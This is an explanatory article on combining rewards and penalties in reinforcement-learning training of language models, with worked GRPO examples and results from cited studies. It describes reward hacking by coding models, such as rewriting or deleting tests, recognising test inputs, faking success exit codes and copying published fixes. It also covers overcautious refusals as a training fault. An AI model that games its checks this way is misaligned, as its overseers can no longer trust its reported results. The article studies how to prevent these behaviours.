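# Combining rewards for good behaviour with penalties for bad behaviour in language model training

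## What hybrid rewards are and why they are used

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, with a score called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from examples. A hybrid reward has at least one part that rises with wanted behaviour and at least one part that falls with unwanted behaviour. For example, a coding model might gain a point when its program passes the tests and lose two points when it has edited the test file. A chat model might gain points for a helpful answer and lose points for a dangerous one. Some researchers use the term differently, for a blend of a hard right-or-wrong score and a continuous quality score, which need not include a penalty.

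### One training step

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The training program takes a prompt from a dataset, samples several responses from the model, and gives each one a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring responses more probable, and the loop repeats with the adjusted model.

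The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one response that the policy samples during training. For an agent that runs commands on a computer, a rollout includes the whole sequence of commands. A rollout's score can come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on human or AI judgements to rate responses. The score can also come from a program that checks the response against unit tests or an answer key, in which case it is called a verifiable reward.

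The policy writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but the score usually arrives only once, at the end, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. A single number has to serve for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. The algorithm therefore needs some standard against which to call that number good or bad. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains another network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average score as the standard. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

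Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. Leaving aside a limit on how far one update may go, the parameters then move in the direction

g = (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response yᵢ on prompt x, and the gradient ∇ log π points towards parameters that make that response more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others for the same prompt, GRPO runs often use many more samples per prompt than older methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes, and the DeepSeekMath run used 64.

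Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed leaving out the division, so that the advantage is simply

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − μ

They object to dividing by σ because it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, where σ is small. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update for a prompt is σ times the contrast between the average gradients of the correct and the incorrect rollouts. Without the division, it is σ² times the same contrast. In a group of eight rollouts, σ is about 0.33 for a prompt with one correct rollout and 0.5 for an evenly split prompt. For the same contrast, the harder prompt's update is therefore about 66% as large as the even one's with the division and about 44% as large without it.

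Whether the extra weight is a defect depends on what the developers want. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, the simulated policy was nothing like a language model, since it had one parameter per problem.

### Only differences between rollouts matter

Suppose a group has two rollouts with rewards 1 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are +0.5 and −0.5, and dividing them by the standard deviation σ, also 0.5, gives advantages of +1 and −1. If the rewards are 0 and −1 instead, the mean is −0.5, but the deviations and advantages are the same. In general, adding a constant c to every reward in the group also adds c to the mean μ, so (Rᵢ + c) − (μ + c) = Rᵢ − μ, and σ does not change. The advantages therefore stay the same whether or not the deviations are divided by σ.

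Whether a score acts as a reward or a penalty depends only on how it compares with the scores of other rollouts for the same prompt, so adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting a point for each wrong one result in the same training. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the last rollout becomes less likely even though its reward is positive. In a group with −1, −3 and −3, the rollout at −1 becomes more likely despite its penalty.

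GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group mean, so subtracting a fixed penalty changes the update only if at least one rollout in the group avoids the penalty. If every rollout shows the bad behaviour, the penalty cancels out. A flat penalty therefore cannot correct a behaviour that the policy always shows until sampling happens to produce a rollout without it. Some other methods compare each reward with a fixed reference value, and for them the sign of a reward does matter.

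### The KL penalty

Most accounts of this kind of training also mention a charge of a different sort. The full objective is often to maximise

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E[R] is the expected reward, π_ref is a reference policy (usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began) and β sets the price. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses sampled from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the original model would rarely have written.

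Clay and colleagues use this KL penalty to prevent reward hacking (explained below) and to keep the language fluent. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is particularly needed with a reward model, which learned from text the reference policy produced and so gives reliable ratings only for similar text. They don't see this problem with a rule-based checker, so they set β to zero, which also saves the memory and computation the reference model needs. Their argument is more convincing for an answer key than for a test suite the policy can edit.

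Implementations differ in where they apply the KL penalty. PPO pipelines commonly subtract it from the reward at each token. *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the training loss instead, with a coefficient β of 0.04, which keeps it out of the advantage calculation. Either way, it penalises distance from the starting model whether the new behaviour is better or worse, so a KL penalty alone does not make a reward hybrid.

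### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task properly. In a well-known example from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

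The learning algorithm had worked correctly, since circling earned a higher score than racing. DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for intermediate steps meant to make a goal easier to learn, and observed that these points had changed which policy was optimal.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several known reward hacks by language models that write code: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and exiting early with a status code that signals success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed scoring rule and those that exploit a loosely constrained environment, though the boundary between them is fuzzy. This distinction helps in choosing a fix, which is to change what earns reward in the first case and to close the loophole in the environment in the second.

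### One coding task under three schemes

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for a prompt that asks for a bug fix: an honest fix that works, an honest attempt that fails, one that rewrites the tests so that they pass, and an empty response. The table gives each rollout's reward under three schemes, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Rollout | +1 for passing tests | −2 for tampering | Both |
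|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, works | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.41) |
| Honest, fails | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (+0.58) | 0 (0.00) |
| Rewrites the tests | 1 (+1.00) | −2 (−1.73) | −1 (−1.41) |
| Empty | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (+0.58) | 0 (0.00) |

If developers only reward passing tests, a working fix and rewritten tests earn the same reward. On a hard bug, rewriting a test is far easier than repairing the program, so most of the passing rollouts may come from tampering, and each update makes tampering more common. If developers only penalize tampering, the model no longer gains by rewriting tests, but an empty answer scores as well as a working fix. Only the combination scores an honest working fix above both tampering and an empty answer.

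The size of the penalty matters. If it were half a point instead of two, the tampering rollout would end with a reward of 0.5 against a group mean of 0.375, and training would still make it more likely. But whenever the task is too hard for the policy to produce a working fix, this becomes the penalty-only scheme, and an honest failure and an empty answer receive the same reward whatever the size of the penalty.

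*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested all three schemes on language-model agents. The tasks imitate system administration and customer service, with rules that don't affect whether the task succeeds, such as checking a precondition before acting. Agents trained on the outcome alone learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero on every random seed, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. (A model that may answer "I don't know" can avoid penalties in a similar way.) Training on both brought violations close to zero while success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

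The penalty alone does not explain the combined result, however, because the recipe also included a reward for the compliant action, a few scripted demonstrations and a gradual withdrawal of the extra signals. Without the reward and the demonstrations, the penalty did not reliably produce behaviour that was both clean and successful. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell tasks, the recipe cut destructive actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, but both versions of the agent solved only about a tenth of the tasks. The result is therefore good evidence that the recipe reduces harm, but weak evidence about how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success rate.

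*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports evidence from a stronger coding model. When the team trained a model on software repair with passing tests as the only reward, an average of 28.57% of its attempts on three benchmarks passed using a flagged shortcut, and 40.22% passed cleanly. After training with an added penalty for flagged shortcuts, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The rise in clean passes is more informative than the drop in shortcuts, because a penalty that only discouraged shortcuts would have left clean passes flat or lower. The rise is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, since the same monitor triggered the penalties and classified the passes, and a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean.

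In the team's figures, rollouts that used the textbook shortcut of tampering with the tests passed less often than average (47.29% against 59.99%), in an environment that the engineers had already hardened. Rollouts that retrieved an existing copy of the solution passed more often, at 72.34%.

The obvious alternative to penalising an exploit is to harden the training environment so that the exploit no longer works. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores protected test files so that edits cannot affect the score, and deletes the version history and leftover builds from which models had been copying fixes. Where hardening works, it seems clearly better than a penalty, because developers don't have to choose the penalty's size or worry about a detector misfiring. The Qwen Team argues that hardening cannot cover everything, because some shortcuts, such as looking up a published fix, arise from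 how the policy gathers information. Penalties make most sense for exploits that developers can detect but cannot prevent.

### Keeping a learning signal

Hybrid designs are used to block simple exploits and to keep a learning signal, which means that at least two rollouts in a group must differ in reward. If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, each Rᵢ equals μ, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula with division is undefined, but in practice the advantage is zero.)

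With right-or-wrong scoring, identical rewards are common. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when p is one half but about 66% when p is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. At 64, the share would still be 17%, and 11.2% were problems that the model had always or never solved in its recorded attempts. *DAPO* (2025) discards such prompts and samples others until the batch is full, which requires extra generation and still makes no use of the failures.

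A second signal can separate rollouts that the first one leaves tied. Write the reward as R = O + wP, where O is the outcome, P is a score for conduct along the way and w is its weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + w² · Var(P) + 2w · Cov(O, P)

When every rollout fails, O is the same for all of them, so Var(O) and the covariance are zero and only w² · Var(P) remains. Li and Shi illustrate this with four attempts at a bug fix that all fail the hidden test. The outcome reward alone would produce no update. Penalising the attempts that edited test files or ran destructive commands, and rewarding those that ran the tests, gives the four attempts different rewards.

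One experiment used a chain of file operations in which the policy had to complete every stage to succeed. With outcome reward alone, 65% of training iterations produced no update. DAPO's resampling reduced this to 54% but required 5.6 times as much generation. A channel that penalised breaking rules and rewarded meeting obligations reduced it to 8% with no extra sampling.

A training signal can change a model's behaviour without getting it to solve the task. In another of Li and Shi's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on real software bugs that it could essentially never fix. With outcome reward alone, it stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the added reward channel, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other, but still fixed nothing. Part of that increase follows from the reward design, since running tests and making edits earned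 credit.

An update can only raise the probability of responses that the policy samples. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it learned to do so after some 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. Penalties for other faults would have made rewards differ across the smaller model's rollouts without making the model more likely to produce the quotation.

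This use of penalties risks the inaction trap. A penalty restores the signal in groups where no rollout succeeds, but there it may be the only thing that moves the policy, and it pushes the policy towards whatever avoids the penalty most easily, which is usually doing nothing. Li and Shi advise penalising only specific, checkable bad actions, never lack of progress, and keeping the outcome reward as the main driver.

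Yang and colleagues object more broadly that each component added to a reward gives the policy another thing to exploit, so a sparse reward is harder to hack. A policy rewarded for running the tests can earn that reward by running them repeatedly without fixing anything, and a penalty for editing the test file does not apply to a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

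## Four ways to combine a reward and a penalty

In the bug-fixing example, the developers added the two scores. A weighted sum is the most common way to combine a reward with a penalty, but developers can also multiply the scores, use one score to determine whether the other counts, or set a limit on violations.

In this example, a chat model's responses get two scores between 0 and 1, h for helpfulness and s for safety. A fully safe response has s = 1, so 1 − s measures the size of the violation. A user asks how thieves steal cars, and the model samples four responses. Response A gives complete working instructions, and B gives a general overview with advice on protecting a car. C is a one-line refusal. D is an overview that includes a few details a thief could use. The table shows their rewards under three of the rules. The constraint has no column because its penalty weight changes during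 training.

| Response | h | s | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Product | Gate at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C: bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D: borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |

### The weighted sum

r = h − λ(1 − s)

The penalty weight λ sets how much helpfulness a full violation cancels. With λ = 0.5, the borderline answer gets the highest reward, and the full violation scores higher than the refusal. The group's mean reward is 0.4875, so A's reward of 0.5 gives it a slightly positive advantage, and a GRPO update would make complete instructions for stealing a car more likely. With λ = 1, the safe partial answer gets the highest reward and the full violation scores lowest.

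B overtakes D once λ exceeds 0.6, and C overtakes A once it exceeds 0.8. Above 1.4, D falls below C, and the policy does better to refuse than to attempt an answer that might turn out borderline. In general, response i scores below a safer response j when

λ > (hᵢ − hⱼ) / (sⱼ − sᵢ)

The weight λ a developer needs therefore depends on how much helpfulness a violation adds. This varies from prompt to prompt, so a single λ can be too low for one and too high for another.

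The sum also still ranks responses by helpfulness when they are equally unsafe. If every rollout in a group is a full violation, the penalty cancels out and the advantages depend only on h. The update then makes the most useful criminal instructions more likely, and raising λ does not prevent this.

### The product

r = h · s

OpenAI used this rule in the safety training of GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) credit that training with making responses safer and more helpful. A response that fully complies with the content policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between.

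Full violations all score zero, however helpful they are. A group containing only full violations produces no update, so the policy learns neither to violate more skilfully nor to stop. If the group contains even one safe and somewhat helpful rollout, all the violations get a negative advantage.

Under the product, extra helpfulness raises the reward more when the response is safer. Raising h by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward at s = 1, 0.05 for the borderline answer, and nothing for the full violation. Likewise, making a nearly useless response safer adds almost nothing. If the grader gave a bare refusal h = 0, the refusal would tie with the full violation. Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem by counting indirect helpfulness, so a refusal that explains itself and offers safe alternatives can receive a high h.

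The product has no λ to tune, but it depends on where zero falls on each score's scale. Adding 1 to every h doesn't change training with the sum, but with the product, the refusal would score 1.2 and the borderline answer 0.95, reversing their order. Negative scores cause a worse problem, because multiplying two of them gives a positive reward.

With several penalties, a plain product lets any one of them wipe out the whole reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, avoids this by bounding each factor. Its reward for the reasoning process is

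Q = S · (1 − λ₁r₁) · (1 − λ₂r₂) · (1 − λ₃r₃) · (1 − λ₄r₄) · κ

where S rewards useful steps, each r is the share of steps with a particular fault, and κ shrinks slowly as the response gets longer. Every λ is below 1, so no fault can reduce the reward to zero. Because κ multiplies S, a short response without useful steps gains nothing from being short, whereas in a sum its brevity could make up for poor reasoning. Bounding has a cost in safety training, though. With a factor of 1 − 0.9(1 − s), the full violation A would keep a reward of 0.1, and full violations would again differ according to their helpfulness, on a tenth of the scale.

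### The gate

r = h if s ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

With the threshold t at 0.8, A and D both score zero. The group mean is 0.2, so only B has a positive advantage. The product is more lenient at first because D's score of 0.45 is above the group mean of about 0.31. Early updates therefore make borderline answers more likely too, until B becomes common enough to raise the mean above D's score.

A gate suits cases where developers can say exactly what is unacceptable, but it does not reward partial improvement. A group containing only full violations and borderline answers produces no update, so a policy that starts out unsafe cannot learn to be safe gradually. Near the threshold, a small grading error can change the reward from zero to h. Above the threshold, additional safety does not increase the reward. The threshold must also be chosen as carefully as λ, since at t = 0.5 the borderline answer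 would receive the highest reward, 0.9.

When it isn't obvious which score should be the gate, the choice can decide whether training works at all. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems with one score for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. The brevity score amounts to a penalty for long responses. The table shows results on held-out problems after training. "Solved" is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, and length is in tokens.

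| Rule | 1.7B model: solved | Length | 4B model: solved | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 328 | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 9 | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 20.2% | 40 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 14.2% | 9 | 21.9% | 9 |
| Constraint | 14.0% | 9 | 22.2% | 9 |
| Gate on correctness | 45.3% | 220 | 58.1% | 175 |

Most of the rules taught the models to write nine-token responses containing little but a guess. A proof in the paper explains why the equal sum fails. Suppose a quick guess always earns the brevity point, and a response satisfies both scores with probability η. Outside those cases, a serious attempt is correct with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. The guess then has the higher expected reward, by

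(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Even if serious attempts succeed 90% of the time, idealised training produces a policy that always guesses, regardless of the starting policy.

The minimum rule is more surprising, because it gives no credit for a short wrong answer. When both scores are either 0 or 1, their minimum equals their product and also equals a strict gate, so its collapse counts against those rules too. The gate that worked differs in one respect. With c for correct and b for brief, its reward is

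r = c · (1 + b) / 2

Under the gate, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5, and a correct short one 1. Under the minimum, a correct long answer earns nothing. The untrained models' responses averaged nearly 500 tokens and were almost never both correct and short, so the few that earned anything under the minimum early in training were probably lucky guesses. The gate's half point rewards long correct solutions while the policy learns to shorten them. With the gate, 33.2% of the 4B model's responses were both correct and short, against 20.5% with the minimum, even though the minimum rewards only such responses.

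In another test, the second score rewarded any negative final answer, imitating a flaw in a grader. On the 4B model, giving the flawed score a weight of 0.1 did almost no harm. On the 1.7B model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to negative answers nearly all the time. The gate performed as well as training on correctness alone. One reason the small weights failed is that when every rollout in a group is wrong, only the flawed score can differ between rollouts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the weight.

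To decide which score should act as the gate, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each score alone for 300 steps and choose the score whose training moves the policy least from its starting point. This method picked correctness every time. The competing scores were artificial and very easy to earn, so this was not a hard test, and the collapses were probably more complete than most developers would see. In safety training, developers usually already know which score must come first.

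### The constraint

maximise E[h] while E[1 − s] ≤ d

Here d is the highest average violation that the developers will accept. The usual way to solve such a problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the training program adjusts as it goes. At any moment the policy trains on the weighted sum h − λ(1 − s). After each batch, the program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average violation − d))

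where α is a step size. The weight rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it.

Suppose the four responses are equally common, so the average violation is 0.375, and let d = 0.05, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. The first update raises λ to about 0.66, and B now scores higher than D. If the policy has barely changed by the next batch, the second update raises λ to about 0.83, and the refusal now scores higher than the full violation. Developers have to choose the limit d, but they don't have to guess the weight λ.

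A limit on the average still permits some violations. In this example, the best policy within the limit gives the borderline answer 10% of the time and the safe partial answer 90% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.63. The weight settles around 0.6, where B and D earn the same reward. Across many prompts, training would tend to concentrate violations where they add the most helpfulness, and those may be the requests that developers worry about.

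In an early demonstration with language models, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As training raised either score, a separate evaluation of text quality and diversity improved at first and then got worse. They called this turning point a proxy point. They found that the best combination of proxy points differed from the points found for each score alone, because the scores were correlated.

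The most successful version kept the policy close to the original model while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. Its multipliers could range from −1 to 1. A score had a positive weight below its proxy point and a negative weight above it, so the same measurement could act as a reward or a penalty. This version finished slightly ahead of the other constrained methods and clearly ahead of fixed weights, and it held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets set 10% too low made quality level off early, and targets set 10% too high brought back the original problem.

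Finding the proxy points for this method took ten training runs, as many as the team used to tune the fixed weights, and required access to the true evaluation. Searching for the points during a single run later reduced the amount of training needed. A version that maximised the scores while capping each one did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. The mathematics behind the method guarantees only that the average policy over training converges, not that the final policy does.

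Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in the same year, applying a constraint to harmful chat responses. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, called the cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes its objective as E[r − λ(c − d)], where r is the helpfulness score, c is the cost, d is the limit on the cost, and λ is the multiplier that weights the penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots the multiplier of a related method during training. As intended, it rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls afterwards. Loosening the limit made responses more helpful but less harmless.

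However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. When costs can be negative, averaging them also lets very safe responses offset harmful ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls safety compensation. Under Safe RLHF, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training. The paper's alternative replaces each cost c with max(c, 0) to prevent this offsetting, and only a few unsafe samples per batch remained.

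Evidence on whether constraints beat simpler rules is mixed. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, the constraint collapsed along with the sum. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful GRPO*, got the opposite result with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Training on the answers alone produced a model whose reasoning contradicted its final answer 26.1% of the time. They added scores for consistency and for accurate reference to the image:

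| Rule | Accuracy | Contradictory reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer score only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Sum | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Product | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Fixed multipliers | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Adjusted multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

One likely reason for the difference is that Kancheti and colleagues measured consistency only on correct answers. Otherwise, the policy could have met the requirement with wrong answers that followed from wrong reasoning. In the brevity test, by contrast, a wrong answer could satisfy the second score. A constraint seems to need this kind of restriction whenever the policy can easily satisfy it without doing the task.

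With the multipliers fixed at 1, the method already achieved more than half of the accuracy gain and the lowest rate of contradictions, so adjusting them contributed less than the table might suggest. Kancheti and colleagues credit most of the improvement to normalising each score separately before adding them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that the normalisation affects whether changing a multiplier changes the policy. Multiplying the scores did badly here, as it did in the brevity test, because a correct answer got no credit for correctness when its second score was zero.

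### Dropping, subtracting or limiting a known exploit

Developers who discover that a reward model favours a fault can stop rewarding the fault, penalise it, or limit how often it occurs. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. Its method starts with a model that has learned to exploit its reward, and infers a reward function by comparing the model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The method then splits this function into many small features. Features that contribute unusually strongly on known examples of the exploit form the hacking part of the reward, R_hack, and the rest form the clean part, R_clean.

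They then retrained the model in four ways:

- Dropping: maximise R_clean and ignore R_hack.
- Subtracting: maximise R_clean minus a fixed multiple of R_hack.
- Constraining: maximise R_clean while the average R_hack stays below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original level, with an adjustable multiplier.
- Distilling: sample several responses per prompt, keep the one that scores best after subtraction if its R_hack is low enough, and train the model to imitate it.

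The table shows results for three separate problems. True quality comes from an experiment where the researchers knew the reference reward. The win rate compares responses of equal length from models biased towards long answers. The last two columns come from models that had become too cautious.

| Method | True quality | Win rate | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
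| Original reward | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Dropping | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Subtracting | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Constraining | 4.35 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distilling | 4.12 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Dropping, which removes the credit for the exploit, achieved about four fifths of the best improvement in true quality and a similar share of the reduction in needless refusals. An explicit penalty added a smaller gain. Subtracting and constraining had such similar results that the table gives little reason to prefer either, apart from the effort of choosing a fixed weight. Beigi and colleagues rank distilling last throughout, although it had the highest win rate of the four. They estimate its cost at half that of the other methods.

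The comparison applies only to exploits that developers have recognised, because the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each. If developers can isolate what the reward model wrongly rewards, it makes sense to remove that from the reward first and add a penalty only if the behaviour persists.

### Squashing the scores before adding them

A sum can behave much like a product if developers transform the scores first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, worked this out for reward models trained on pairs of responses. In such a model, the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer. If r is the score of a response and r_ref the score of a reference response, the probability that the person prefers the new response is

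p = sigmoid(r − r_ref) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

They call a response good on a given property if it would beat the reference, and use log p as the reward. For two properties the rewards add up to

log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁ · p₂)

If the judgements on the two properties are independent for a given response, p₁ · p₂ is the probability that the response is good on both, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

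Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two properties, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores both add up to about 4.39, because the second response's excellent score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other. After the transformation, the comparison is between the products of the probabilities, 0.81 and about 0.45. With the standard KL-penalised objective at unit strength, training would favour the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

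The transformation also limits the benefit of improving a response that is already good. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by about 10 with raw scores, but only by about 1.01 with transformed ones. A reward model is unlikely to detect such a small difference reliably, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors. For responses worse than the reference, the transformed score stays nearly linear in the raw score, so unlike the plain product, it still separates a bad response from a terrible one.

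Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The transformed scores improved both properties in more responses than the best of nine weighted sums did, and the two scores were more evenly balanced. In tests with one score at a time, the models also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The reference still needs tuning, and it partly replaces the weight, because a lower reference for helpfulness makes helpfulness stop mattering sooner.

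Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability p as the reward rather than its logarithm, and call the method Preference As Reward (PAR). The logarithm has an upper limit but no lower one, while p always lies between 0 and 1. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO and measured how often its responses beat those of the model before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. After one pass through the data, the model trained on raw rewards won 0.1% of comparisons, the one trained on the log version won 47.6%, and the one trained with PAR won 70.8%.

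Much of that gap depends on when training stops. When Fu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each run, raw rewards reached 70.5%, the log version 72.2% and PAR 69.4%. Bounding the reward gave developers more time to stop training before the model deteriorated, but it did not produce a better model. The extra time is valuable when developers cannot measure true quality continuously.

PAR shapes a single reward, but bounds also matter for hybrid rewards. If h has no upper limit, a large enough gain in h can outweigh the penalty at any fixed λ, and the policy may find that gain by exploiting the reward model. If both scores stay between 0 and 1, a large enough λ prevents this.

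The case for PAR is weaker with GRPO. In Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs, raw rewards did not lead to reward hacking, and PAR helped only slightly, late in training. They suggest that GRPO is more stable because it has no second network to predict the rewards.

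## Setting and normalising the weights

In a weighted sum, the penalty weight λ has to be large enough to make the exploit rarer, but small enough that the task reward still influences training. With GRPO, the weight needed depends on the other rollouts in the group.

### When a penalty discourages an exploit

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts λ if a detector flags an exploit. A group with one rollout of each of the four possible kinds has a mean reward of (2 − 2λ)/4, or 0.5 − 0.5λ. The table gives each rollout's advantage before dividing by the standard deviation, a step that never changes the advantage's sign.

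| Rollout | Reward | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Correct, flagged | 1 − λ | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, clean | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, flagged | −λ | −0.75 | −1 | −1.5 |

At λ = 0.5, the flagged success loses half its reward but still has an advantage of +0.25, so the update makes the exploit more likely. Its advantage is 0.5 − 0.5λ, which turns negative only when λ exceeds 1.

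For other groups, let p be the share of rollouts that are correct and f the share that are flagged. The mean reward is p − λf, and the advantage of a flagged success is

(1 − λ) − (p − λf) = (1 − p) − λ(1 − f)

This is negative when

λ > (1 − p) / (1 − f)

The threshold is therefore the share of wrong rollouts divided by the share of clean ones. Here it is for four groups of eight:

| Correct, clean | Correct, flagged | Wrong, clean | Wrong, flagged | λ must exceed |
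|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The threshold rises above 1 when failed exploits outnumber honest successes, because the failures lower the mean and make a successful exploit look good by comparison. In the bug-fixing example, two of the four rollouts failed and three were clean, so the threshold was two thirds and a penalty of half a point was too small. In the worst case, the threshold for a group of G rollouts is G − 1. A λ above that always works, unless every rollout is flagged and the penalty cancels out.

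A penalty below the threshold can still work in the long run. At λ = 0.5, the clean success has a larger advantage than the flagged one, so both become more common, but the clean one does so faster. As wrong answers disappear, the threshold falls towards zero, and eventually even a small penalty makes the exploit rarer. This depends on the policy finding clean successes. On a task it can solve only by cheating, an exploit earns 0.5 and an honest failure earns 0, so the exploit comes to dominate.

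Too large a penalty has its own cost. At λ = 2, the honest failure has a positive advantage. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the honest success and the honest failure get advantages of 1.34 and 0.45 at λ = 2, but 1.09 and 0.90 at λ = 10. By then the update has almost stopped distinguishing solving the task from failing it cleanly. (Some methods also weight positive and negative advantages unequally, which changes how strongly each one acts but not its sign.)

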